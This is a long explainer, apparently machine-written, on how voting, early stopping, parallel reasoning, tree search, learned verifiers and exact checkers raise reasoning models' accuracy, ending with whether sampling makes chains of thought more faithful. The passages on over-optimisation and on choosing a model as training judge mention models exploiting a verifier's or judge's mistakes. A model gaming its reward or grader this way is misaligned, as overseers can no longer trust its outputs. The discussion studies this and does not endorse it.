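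Overriding the majority vote can correct some answers and spoil others that were right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the two effects separately for three reasoning models that received extra reasoning, program runs or help from another model. With program runs, overall gains were similar but the numbers of spoiled answers differed. A user who can't check the answers may care more about that difference than the overall gain.

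### Stopping early

If 21 of 40 planned chains already agree, the remaining ones can't change the result, so sampling can stop. Methods that stop even earlier, once agreement looks strong enough, need fewer samples still. Loo cites a 2023 method that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

These methods can make the user wait longer because they generate chains one after another, or in small batches, instead of all at once. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with an ordinary vote of 64 chains from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The method used 28% fewer tokens in total, but the user would have had to wait for more than 20 times as many tokens generated in sequence.

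One alternative runs all the chains in parallel and interrupts each one every 500 tokens to make it answer, which gives a running vote before the chains finish. Early majorities were often wrong and unstable, but the eventual winning answer first took the lead, on average, 31% of the way through the longest chain.

That figure overstates the waste because a few chains run much longer than the rest. For the smallest model, the average chain was about 47% as long as the longest. A majority that forms at 31% of the longest chain's length therefore forms about two-thirds of the way through an average chain. The winning answer may also lose the lead temporarily after first taking it.

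Zheng and colleagues turned the finding into two rules, which apply only after a warm-up period. The program stops all the chains once the majority answer has stayed the same for several interruptions, and it drops any chain that has disagreed with the majority several times in a row. For the smallest model, this cut token use by 22% and the wait by 36%, while average accuracy on three competitions rose from 22.8% to 23.3%.

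Fu and colleagues stop individual chains instead. They let 16 chains finish, use them to set a confidence threshold, and cut off any later chain whose confidence falls below it. They also stop sampling once the votes agree strongly enough. This used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a full vote, with equal or better accuracy.

### More chains or different ones

If a model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more chains in the same way won't help. A different result requires changing the distribution the chains are sampled from.

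Suppose one model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A second model has the same rates, but its common wrong answer is different. Given enough samples, a vote among either model's answers alone would pick the wrong one. If each model supplies half the votes, the right answer still gets 40% but each wrong answer gets only 25%, so the right answer wins. Using different prompts or plans with the same model could have a similar effect if they lead to different mistakes.

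Guo and colleagues had a model write four short outlines of different ways to solve a problem, then a separate chain for each outline. Because the model writes the outlines one after another, it can avoid repeating itself, which independent chains can't do. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to work this way and compared it with a similarly trained model that wrote four independent chains. The table shows averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

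| Measure | Independent chains | Chains from outlines |
|---|---|---|
| One random chain | 35.54% | 38.48% |
| Vote of four | 36.61% | 40.51% |
| At least one of four correct | 47.17% | 50.55% |

The vote's accuracy improved by 3.9 points and a single random chain's by 2.9, so most of the gain came from better individual chains, not from more variety among them. This fits the training, which rewarded a set of outlines for the average accuracy of the chains that followed them and did not directly reward variety. The chains still became somewhat more varied, as the number of distinct answers per question among 256 samples rose from 23.5 to 27.6. On the 2025 AIME, the outlines lowered the vote's accuracy by almost 2 points.

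Guo and colleagues also had another model, the standard Qwen3-8B, read the four chains and write a final answer. With independent chains, it scored 48.81%, which is higher than the share of problems where any of the four chains was right, so it must have worked out some of the answers itself. Reading the chains can therefore do better than counting their answers, but part of the gain comes from the second model's own reasoning.

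### Training one model to reason along several paths

ParaThinker, the system Wen and colleagues proposed to address "tunnel vision", uses a single model both to write the chains and to combine them. The model writes up to eight chains at the same time. Each starts with a different numbered marker, to steer it in its own direction, and the model can't see the other chains while writing it. When the first chain finishes, all of them stop. The model then reads all the chains and produces one final answer. Learned labels attached to its internal representations mark which chain each token came from.

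Wen and colleagues trained ParaThinker on about 6,200 problems with several solutions each, taken from stronger models. They started from models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains. These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per path:

| Model | Method | 2 paths | 4 paths | 8 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
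| 1.5B | Vote | 49.3 | 55.4 | 60.4 |
| | ParaThinker | 54.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| 7B | Vote | 67.6 | 72.4 | 76.4 |
| | ParaThinker | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |

With eight paths, ParaThinker beat the best single-chain averages at any length limit, 50.9% and 69.5%, by 12.3 and 7.5 points. Raising the limit for a single chain to 128,000 tokens didn't help, so generating more text doesn't alone explain the gain.

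Wen and colleagues also report that ParaThinker beats voting by 4.3 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger one, averaged over two, four and eight paths. But voting with two paths is no better than picking one chain at random, because any disagreement is a tie. With eight paths, the lead shrinks to 2.8 and 0.6 points. An ordinary vote therefore gives most of ParaThinker's advantage over a single chain, without training.

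Still, when Wen and colleagues pasted eight chains into the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's input and asked for a summary, its average score fell to 35.7%, far below its score with one chain. They attribute the drop to the length of the combined text. ParaThinker can also be combined with voting. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller version scored 43.3% with four paths and 66.7% with voting across 16 such runs. Its approach could in principle also work for tasks where answers can't be tallied, such as writing code, but Wen and colleagues left that for future work.

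In ParaThinker, the paths always split at the start. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to choose when to split. The model reasons in a single chain until it writes a special marker, then explores two or more paths, summarises them and continues the chain. It can split several times or not at all.

Base models have not been trained on text in this format, so Zheng and colleagues had to introduce it gradually. A larger model could produce usable examples for 83.7% of the easy GSM8K problems but for none of a harder set, so they first taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the format on GSM8K. They then used reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding only correct answers that used parallel paths. Finally, they switched to harder problems and rewarded any correct answer, whether or not it used parallel paths.

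The resulting model averaged 48.9% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues describe this 3.8-point difference as an improvement of 8.4%, measured relative to the lower score. The model used parallel paths in only 27.3% of its responses. In a variant of the system, directly rewarding the use of parallel paths raised that share to 80.3% but lowered accuracy on most of the tests.

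During training, the parallel passages also moved towards the end of the response. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model first used them to explore and later to check an answer it already had. They think this was the safer way to earn the reward, because exploring early could lead a model already on the right track into an error. But if the passages only start once the model has an answer, they can't do much to help it recover from a bad opening.

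### Paths that repeat each other

Parallel paths are of little use if they all follow the same reasoning. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of Parallel-R1 and collected 1,156 passages where it split into two paths. GPT-5-mini rated how similar the paths were in approach, structure and technique, and gave 61.81% of the pairs a similarity of at least 0.9. In one pair, both paths used the same observation about how vertices line up to conclude, in slightly different words, that a probability was 1/8.

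Qian and colleagues attribute the repetition among paths to the reward, which depends only on the final answer. Training therefore reinforces whichever approach most reliably produces the right answer, and all the paths converge on it. The 61.81% figure comes from one model's judgement of a single trained copy, so it may not hold for other systems. Some repetition is also expected if the model uses its paths mainly to check an answer.

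Their fix is to give the model an extra reward when its paths begin with different words. The main version compares only the first meaningful token of each path, because each token influences everything after it and penalising overlap between whole paths had worked less well. To keep the model from varying its paths just for the sake of difference, they applied the extra reward in only two of every ten training steps.

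The paths did become more varied. On the 2024 AIME, a measure of how few words they shared rose from 0.58 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy improved much less. Averaged over four tests, pass@1 rose by about one point over the copy of Parallel-R1, from 45.4% to 46.4%. The benefit was clearer with many samples per problem:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 33.3% | 56.0% |
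| Parallel-R1 (copy) | 18.3% | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With the reward for different openings | 18.5% | 40.2% | 57.0% |

On the 2025 AIME, the copy of Parallel-R1 beat ordinary reinforcement learning with few samples but fell behind with 256, as one would expect if it kept returning to the same approaches. The new reward removed that disadvantage, but led ordinary training by only one point at 256 samples.

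More variety among the chains therefore did more to increase the chance that at least one reached a correct answer than the chance that the model chose that answer. Qian and colleagues also note that two paths can start with different words and still follow the same strategy. Rewarding different strategies would require a reliable way to recognise them. They decided against using a model as the judge during training because it would be expensive and the trained model might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

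## Searching over partial chains and checking the steps

Voting uses as much computation on a chain of thought that went wrong in its second line as on a good one. A search method scores chains while they are still incomplete, drops those that look unlikely to succeed and extends the others. This can help even when most chains start badly, because the few good starts then get most of the computation. But the method has to judge chains before they are finished, and if it drops the only good start, extending the rest won't help.

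### Tree of Thoughts

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 on the Game of 24. The player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once and only the four basic operations. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved only 4% of a fairly hard set of puzzles with a single chain. About 60% of its chains failed at the first equation, which was invalid or left numbers that couldn't make 24.

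Tree of Thoughts treats each equation as one step:

1. The model proposes several possible next equations.
2. The model looks at the numbers each equation would leave and rates 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to reach. It rates each candidate three times.
3. The program keeps the five candidates with the best ratings and drops the rest.
4. The process repeats until the candidates have used all four numbers.

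Here are five of the possible first steps for the puzzle above:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | no |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes, 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | yes, 4 × (9 − 3) |

Accurate ratings would eliminate the first two candidates. From 10 − 4 = 6, the model might then propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, and finish with 4 × 6 = 24. A single chain that begins with 4 + 9 has to start over or fail, whereas a tree search can still extend other candidates. This is in effect beam search with the model's own ratings instead of probabilities.

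| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain | 4% |
| Vote of 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

The 49% is the fairest comparison for the full tree, since anyone can check an answer to this game with simple arithmetic. The two methods also used similar amounts of computation. The tree generated 5,500 tokens per puzzle and the 100 chains generated 6,700, although Yao and colleagues list a higher price for the tree ($0.74 against $0.47). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the tree involves about 70 candidates per puzzle, with four calls to the model for each. Keeping only one candidate per step still solved 45% of the puzzles, so more than half of the gain over one chain came from comparing options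 before committing to one.

Yao and colleagues also split the work between two models. When GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, the tree search solved 64% of the puzzles, compared with 31% when the roles were reversed. Good proposals therefore mattered more than good ratings, probably because a few trial calculations are often enough to rate three small numbers.

Partial solutions were harder to rate in small crosswords. The program filled in the most promising word first and backed up whenever the model judged one of the remaining clues impossible to fill. This solved 4 of 20 crosswords and got 60% of the words right, compared with about 16% for a single chain. Without backing up, the program got only 20% right.

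But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct entries, such as "agend", an obsolete word that it took for a misspelling of "agenda". When the researchers stopped the program from dropping rejected entries, it found the solutions to four crosswords, three of which the normal version couldn't solve within 100 steps. The share of correct words still fell to 41.5%, because the search wasted much more effort on bad entries.

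### How later models do on such puzzles

*MDToC* (2025) reports an even larger gain from tree search for a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which solved 9% of the paper's Game of 24 puzzles with one chain and 88% with a tree. Reasoning models can do some of this search within a single chain, by trying an equation, rejecting it and trying another. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of the puzzles, o3 54% and DeepSeek-R1 47%. On the harder half, o3 fell to 22% and DeepSeek-R1 to 32%, while Gemini still solved 65%.

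Methods designed for such tasks have since reached perfect or nearly perfect scores. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100% for a method that reasons both forwards from the numbers and backwards from 24. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports 99.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model, when a selector chose which approach to try. The studies used different sets of puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little.

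The four-number game is also too small to need clever search. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 search paths per puzzle, and an ordinary program can try them all in an instant. Larger versions are much harder to search exhaustively. With six numbers, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts about 31 million ways to order the numbers, group them and choose the operations, compared with 7,680 for four numbers by the same formula.

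In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, searches within its chains. On the 24 game, it tried many equations from the same starting numbers but explored few of them deeply. When it failed, it had usually found a correct answer already but committed to one based on a faulty step. On ZebraLogic puzzles, it followed one long line of deductions with a few splits into cases, and usually failed because it ran out of tokens.

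Newer logic puzzles remain difficult. On *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of the puzzles when it answered directly with its thinking mode off, and 27.3% with it on. As an agent working over many turns, it solved 30.0% with thinking off and 33.3% with thinking on. Working step by step outside the chain was therefore about as effective as thinking inside it, but cost $10.89 per attempt, compared with $3.18 for a direct answer with thinking on. The agent was tested on fewer puzzles, and technical failures ended 20 of its 30 runs with thinking off. It solved the puzzle in nine of the other ten, so it might have done better with more reliable software.

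### Choosing the best of many finished chains

Best-of-N is a simpler alternative to a tree. The model writes N complete chains, a verifier scores each of them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Unlike a vote, this can pick a correct answer that only one chain reached.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of learned verifier. An outcome verifier learns from whether the final answer was right and gives the whole chain one score. A step-level verifier learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two using models based on GPT-4. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that the current verifier had rated highly, because they wanted labels on the errors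 it was most likely to miss.

Their step-level verifier gives each step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being correct, and the score of the chain is the product:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t.$$

Suppose a chain's score is the product of its step probabilities. A chain of three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 scores 0.56. A chain of 20 steps, each with a probability of 0.97, scores 0.54 and ranks lower, although none of its steps looks doubtful. The same penalty on length makes raw probability a poor guide to good chains. Using the lowest step probability as the score removes this penalty, and the longer chain then scores higher, at 0.97 against 0.60.

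With up to 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the step-level verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of the MATH-500 problems. To rule out problems that GPT-4 might have seen in training, Lightman and colleagues also used recent exams, including the AMC, a school mathematics competition. For each question, they applied every method to 100 solutions:

| Exam | Questions | Vote | Outcome verifier | Step-level verifier |
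|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome verifier did worse than a plain majority vote on all three AP exams. It scored higher overall only because of the AMC, where the most common answer was usually wrong. A verifier is most useful on such problems, but on easier ones a mediocre verifier can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

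The large verifiers had different training data, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of label. Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, and those trained with step labels still did better. One likely reason is that a chain can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which an outcome label marks as good.

### A valid step isn't always a promising one

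Best-of-N applies the verifier to finished chains, but search has to score chains after only a few steps. A verifier that works well on finished chains may score partial ones badly. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) explains that a typical verifier can overlook where an incomplete chain is heading. In the logic puzzle about Alex, for instance, "Alex is a vumpus" followed from the facts but led to a dead end. A verifier that checks only whether each step is correct should give that step the top score.

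Lightman and colleagues ran into this problem while collecting their labels. At first, people judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If no candidate made progress, it continued from one that was merely reasonable. Many solutions then got stuck in long series of reasonable steps that barely moved towards an answer. The researchers switched to labelling complete solutions.

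Searching over partial chains requires an estimate of the chance that each will end in the right answer. One can estimate this by sampling continuations and counting the successes, as in the search for decisive steps. Counting successes requires knowing the right answer, so this method can produce training data for a verifier, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes, but can't guide search on a new problem. The estimate is also noisy. With 16 continuations and a true chance of 50%, its standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so one can reliably distinguish two steps only if their chances of success differ a lot.

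Beam search never returns to a chain it has dropped, which makes it risky on long problems even when the scoring is good. If it has a 90% chance of keeping at least one good chain at each step, it has a 73% chance of still having one after three steps, 35% after ten and 0.5% after 50.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected branch. It builds its tree in repeated rounds:

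1. Starting from the question, the program follows the tree downwards, using a selection rule at each fork.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the model adds a new step.
3. The program estimates how promising the new position is, either by finishing the chain and checking the answer or by using a learned score.
4. It adds this result to the averages of all the steps that led there.

The usual selection rule picks the step $s$ with the highest value of

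$$Q(s)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(s)}},$$

where $Q(s)$ is the average result after step $s$, $n(s)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of times it has reached the fork, and $c$ controls how much it explores. The first term favours steps that have worked well and the second favours steps with few trials.

Suppose the program has reached a fork 20 times. It tried step A 16 times, with an average result of 0.6, and step B 4 times, with an average of 0.4. With $c=1$, A scores 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03 and B scores 0.4 + 0.87 = 1.27, so the program tries B next. B's second term shrinks as the program tries it more, so if its results stay poor, the search goes back to A. A few unlucky early results therefore don't rule out a step permanently, whereas in beam search they would.

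*Everything of Thoughts* (2023) applied Monte Carlo tree search to the Game of 24, with a reward of 1 for a valid way to make 24 and −1 otherwise. It trained small networks on 1,225 puzzles to guide the search and tested them on 137 others. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection* lists the method's success rate as 85.4%, compared with 93.7% for a later method that searches several trees. The game suits this approach because a program can score the final result exactly and a solution takes only three steps. A proof may need hundreds of steps, with an enormous number of ways to write each one.

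### Branching only at uncertain points

A tree that branches at every step wastes effort where the next step is obvious. In their study of where errors begin, Zhu and colleagues found spikes in entropy at the start of many errors. GUARD, the method they built on this, writes one chain and branches only at such spikes:

1. At the start of each paragraph, the program checks whether the entropy of the next token is above the 90th percentile for the chain so far.
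2. If it is, the model writes three short continuations of 200 tokens. One is ordinary greedy decoding, one begins with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:".
3. The program keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and drops the others.
4. Once the chain has used 80% of its token limit, branching stops. If the model then writes "Wait", the program replaces the word with the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer.

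Zhu and colleagues tested GUARD on eight sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per chain. The table shows average accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The first two models learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains, and the third is QwQ-32B.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 36.2% (6,600) | 51.3% (6,000) | 61.8% (6,600) |
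| Vote of four | 42.6% (24,400) | 53.4% (21,800) | 63.1% (21,800) |
| Tree of Thoughts | 35.8% (15,500) | 54.5% (14,900) | 62.7% (16,300) |
| GUARD | 45.0% (7,300) | 59.8% (6,700) | 71.3% (7,500) |

GUARD had the highest accuracy with all three models and used only slightly more tokens than a single chain. Tree of Thoughts more than doubled the token count but raised accuracy by only 3.2 points with the 7B model and 0.9 with the 32B model, and it slightly lowered the smallest model's accuracy. In this version of Tree of Thoughts, each model scored its own steps, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters probably scores them unreliably.

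However, the branching may contribute less than the table suggests. Without the forced stop near the end, GUARD scored 53.0% with the 7B model, only 1.7 points more than a single chain. A chain that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, so some of the gain probably came from the forced stop helping more chains finish in time. A higher limit might therefore shrink GUARD's lead. The branches seem to matter when combined with the forced stop, since removing any one of the three branches lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points. But no variant used the forced stop alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the branching adds.

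The results also depend on the settings. Moving the entropy threshold to the 95th percentile lowered the 7B model's score from 59.8% to 54.8%. The published settings were the best of those compared on the same eight tests, so they might do somewhat worse on new ones. The continuation with the lowest entropy is also the one the model is most confident about, and a model can be confident in a wrong step.

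Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, use learned scores instead of entropy. At every paragraph break, their program compares possible first words for the next step, such as "Wait", "So" and "Then". One score predicts which word a larger model would choose, and the other predicts how much closer the word would bring the chain to its end. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points for a 1.5B model and 3.5 points for a 7B model, and the chains became about 22% shorter.

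Much of the benefit probably comes from the larger model. When Ling and colleagues had it write only the first token of each step, which made up 2.9% of the text, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 6.2%. This resembles the experiment in which a base model improved when some of its tokens came from a trained model. Ling and colleagues also limited each chain to 4,096 tokens, which favours any method that shortens the text.

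### When harder search finds more convincing errors

Any learned verifier makes mistakes, and search tends to find them. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring chain, which can be a wrong one if the verifier misses its error. The more chains the model writes, the more likely it is that at least one contains an error the verifier misses. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Suppose 30% of a model's chains are right. Another 1% are wrong but so convincing that the verifier rates them above every right chain, and it rates the remaining 69% below every right chain. Best-of-N then returns a right answer if there is at least one right chain and no convincing error, which has a probability of

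$$0.99^N-0.69^N.$$

An exact checker that never accepts a wrong chain needs only one right chain, so its success rate is $1-0.7^N$.

| Chains | Learned verifier | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | almost 100% |

This verifier makes a serious mistake on only one chain in 100. It is very useful for choosing among ten chains, but using it to choose among 1,000 is worse than using no verifier. The wrong answers it accepts are also the most convincing ones, so a person who reads the selected chain may miss the error too.

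Real verifiers don't have to fail so abruptly. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, the step-level verifier's lead over voting kept growing as the number of solutions increased. Training the verifier on labels of its own convincing mistakes may have helped.

Salmani, Javanmard and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning*, found clearer problems with scoring unfinished chains. They had eight reasoning models write 128 chains for each competition problem and paused every chain after 4,000 tokens. A probe trained to predict success from the model's activations then chose which chains to continue. On one problem, the 16 chains with the highest scores were all wrong, while 16 chosen at random included 7 that were right. The top chains had very similar activations, so the probe probably made much the same mistake about all of them.

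Giving the probe more chains to choose from did not make up for its weak scoring. With a 7B model, when the probe picked four chains from 32, at least one was right for 58.1% of the problems. When it picked four from 128, the figure fell to 56.4%. Choosing at random did better in both cases. With a smaller Qwen3 model, the larger pool raised the figure slightly, from 62.1% to 63.1%.

Similar chains tend to fail together, and Salmani and colleagues improved the selection by taking this into account. If two chains each have a 60% chance of being right but always succeed or fail together, keeping both gives a 60% chance that at least one is right. Replacing one of them with an independent chain that has only a 40% chance raises this to 76%. With the 7B model, a method based on this idea found a right chain for 58.8% of the problems when choosing from 32 chains and 59.7% when choosing from 128.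 Choosing the most unusual chains without regard to quality was less reliable, since some chains are unusual only because they are bad.

Step-level verifiers can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning. Li and colleagues tested a mathematics-trained verifier on logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 game. Experts agreed that only 9% of the steps it flagged were unsupported, compared with 78% for the researchers' own method, which tracked what the chain had established so far. In one logic puzzle, the verifier missed a step that contradicted an assumption made 24 steps earlier, and flagged the step where the model correctly abandoned that assumption. The test was demanding because the researchers made the verifier flag the same share of the text as their own method, even if its scores weren't low enough to suggest an error. But a search that relied on these scores would often have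 dropped the wrong chains.

### Exact checkers

For some tasks, a program can check an answer or a step exactly, so an error can't pass just because it sounds convincing. For example, the program can confirm that an expression uses the four given numbers and equals 24, or that an arrangement satisfies every clue in a logic puzzle.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) applies such checks while a reasoning model is still writing. At intervals, a copy of the model reads the chain and extracts the facts that need checking, such as the moves so far in a maze. A program tests them against the rules while the original model continues. If the program finds a violation, it deletes the text after that point, adds a description of the problem and lets the model try again. After five failed corrections, the system answers "No solution" instead of returning an answer that breaks the rules.

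This brought reasoning models close to perfect accuracy on mathematical and logical tasks. It did better than other verification methods at every computing budget that Bhat and colleagues tested, with larger gains on harder tasks. Errors can still get through if the copy of the model extracts the wrong facts or if the rules don't cover everything that matters.

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a whole proof. Lean is a programming language in which proofs can be written, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Someone still has to read the formal statement carefully to check that it matches the question people care about, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

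Even when proofs can be checked exactly, unfinished ones are still hard to judge. Lean accepts a true statement that doesn't help complete the proof, just as a logic checker would accept "Alex is a vumpus", so a search must still choose which valid steps to extend without knowing which will help. A bad choice wastes computing time but can't produce a false theorem, so it is reasonable to run very many unreliable attempts.

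Frontier models produce many such attempts on research-level mathematics. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made 20 attempts at each of 100 questions and solved 44 at least once, although only 15% of its attempts were right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 in the same number of attempts. Its Deep Think mode, which uses more computation per answer, solved 56 in three attempts per question. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 91. When most attempts fail, a researcher who doesn't know the answer needs a reliable way to recognise the correct ones.

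The largest example so far is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Nobody could have read everything the agents wrote, but a computer checked the final proof, so errors in the abandoned attempts don't affect the result.

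It is disputed how much of the approach the agents found themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A computer check can show that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The Xena Project (November 2026) found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. A proof assistant would reject a step that relied on the wrong sign, but the same error can be hard to spot in ordinary mathematical prose. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it counts only the errors found within a day.

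## Whether sampling and search make the stated reasoning more faithful

Voting and search can raise accuracy by selecting a better chain from those a model has written. Selecting a chain doesn't change how faithfully it describes the model's reasoning, so any gain in faithfulness must come from selecting chains that were already more faithful or from changing how the model writes them.

### What a vote leaves unchanged

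Suppose a model writes two chains that both conclude that 221 isn't prime. In the first, it states that 7 × 31 = 221. In the second, it divides 221 by 7, gets a remainder of 4, and then finds that 13 × 17 = 221. The chains contradict each other, but a vote counts only their answers, so the result is a unanimous "not prime". The vote also can't show whether the model recalled the answer both times.

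Voting can still affect which chain a user sees, if the program displays one that reached the winning answer. In the study by Shen and colleagues, experts judged chains with correct answers to be faithful more often than chains with wrong answers, so a vote that raises accuracy might also raise the share of displayed chains that are faithful. This evidence is weak because the comparison mixes easy questions with hard ones.

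Voting may not remove a bias that affects every sample. It amplifies the bias if a misleading hint makes a wrong answer the most common one, and suppresses it if the hint is too weak to do that. Either way, the chains don't become more likely to mention the hint.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports a case in which language models stood in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the errors for the worst-represented group.

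Weighting the votes better doesn't remove this problem. Iwase and colleagues regenerated part of the chain and weighted each answer by how often it came back. This matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, but a strong hint in the prompt would make a wrong answer come back too.

### A direct test with four models

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, directly tested how voting affects faithfulness. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 chains per problem, at a temperature of 0.7. In a version of the early-answering test, Mehta also asked each model to answer without a chain, and scored a chain as faithful if its answer differed from that one.

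| Model | Chains per problem | Accuracy of the vote | Share of chains scored as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 78.0% | 0.540 |
| | 5 | 90.0% | 0.510 |
| | 20 | 86.0% | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 78.0% | 0.270 |
| | 5 | 74.3% | 0.891 |
| | 20 | 74.3% | 0.661 |

Scores for the other two models, from Google and DeepSeek, changed much less. Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to write several chains, changing answers that were right at first.

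However, Claude wrote each chain independently, so it had no way to react to the number of chains. If $a_i$ is the answer from chain $i$ and $a_0$ is the no-reasoning answer, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1(a_i\neq a_0)\right]=P(a_1\neq a_0)$$

for every $N$. Drawing more chains makes the estimate more precise but can't move it systematically. Nor is a jump from 0.27 to 0.89 plausible as chance, because the standard error of each average over 100 problems is at most 0.05. Something in the measuring procedure must have changed between the runs.

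Claude's figures also conflict with each other. In the single-chain run, 78% of the chains were right and 73% matched the no-reasoning answer, so at least 51% did both, which means Claude got at least 51 of the 100 problems right without reasoning. In the five-chain run, only 10.9% of the chains matched the no-reasoning answer. If the no-reasoning answers stayed the same, as they nearly should at the temperature of zero that Mehta used for them, at least 40% of the chains in the five-chain run were wrong on problems Claude had got right without reasoning. An individual chain's accuracy would have had to fall from 78% to 60% or less just because Mehta asked for more chains.

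One possible cause is the program that extracted the answers. It looked for several text patterns, such as a number after an equals sign at the end of a line, and otherwise took the last number in the response. If it extracted the wrong number, it would mark a correct chain as wrong and usually score it as faithful, because that number would differ from the no-reasoning answer. A single-chain accuracy of 78% is suspiciously low for these models. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached the same score with voting in 2022, and GPT-5.2 scored 99% on GSM8K problems when Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it the first part of a correct solution.

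The reported figures also have smaller problems. Claude's 74.3% can't be a share of 100 problems, which suggests that some results are missing. Mehta gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.23–0.31 for Claude's single-chain score, which is narrower than the roughly 0.18–0.36 that 100 yes-or-no results would give.

Even without these problems, many chains would score as unfaithful just because a strong model can do school arithmetic without them. Wrong chains can also score better than correct ones. In one of Mehta's examples, the question is how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, and five chains answered 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10. If the no-reasoning answer was 10, which is correct, the three wrong chains would count as faithful and the two right ones as unfaithful.

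A better experiment would draw one set of 20 chains per problem and use subsets of it for the smaller votes. It could then compare the faithfulness of the chains that reached the winning answer with that of the rest, since a vote could change the faithfulness of what a user reads only by selecting among chains.

### Correct answers with flawed working

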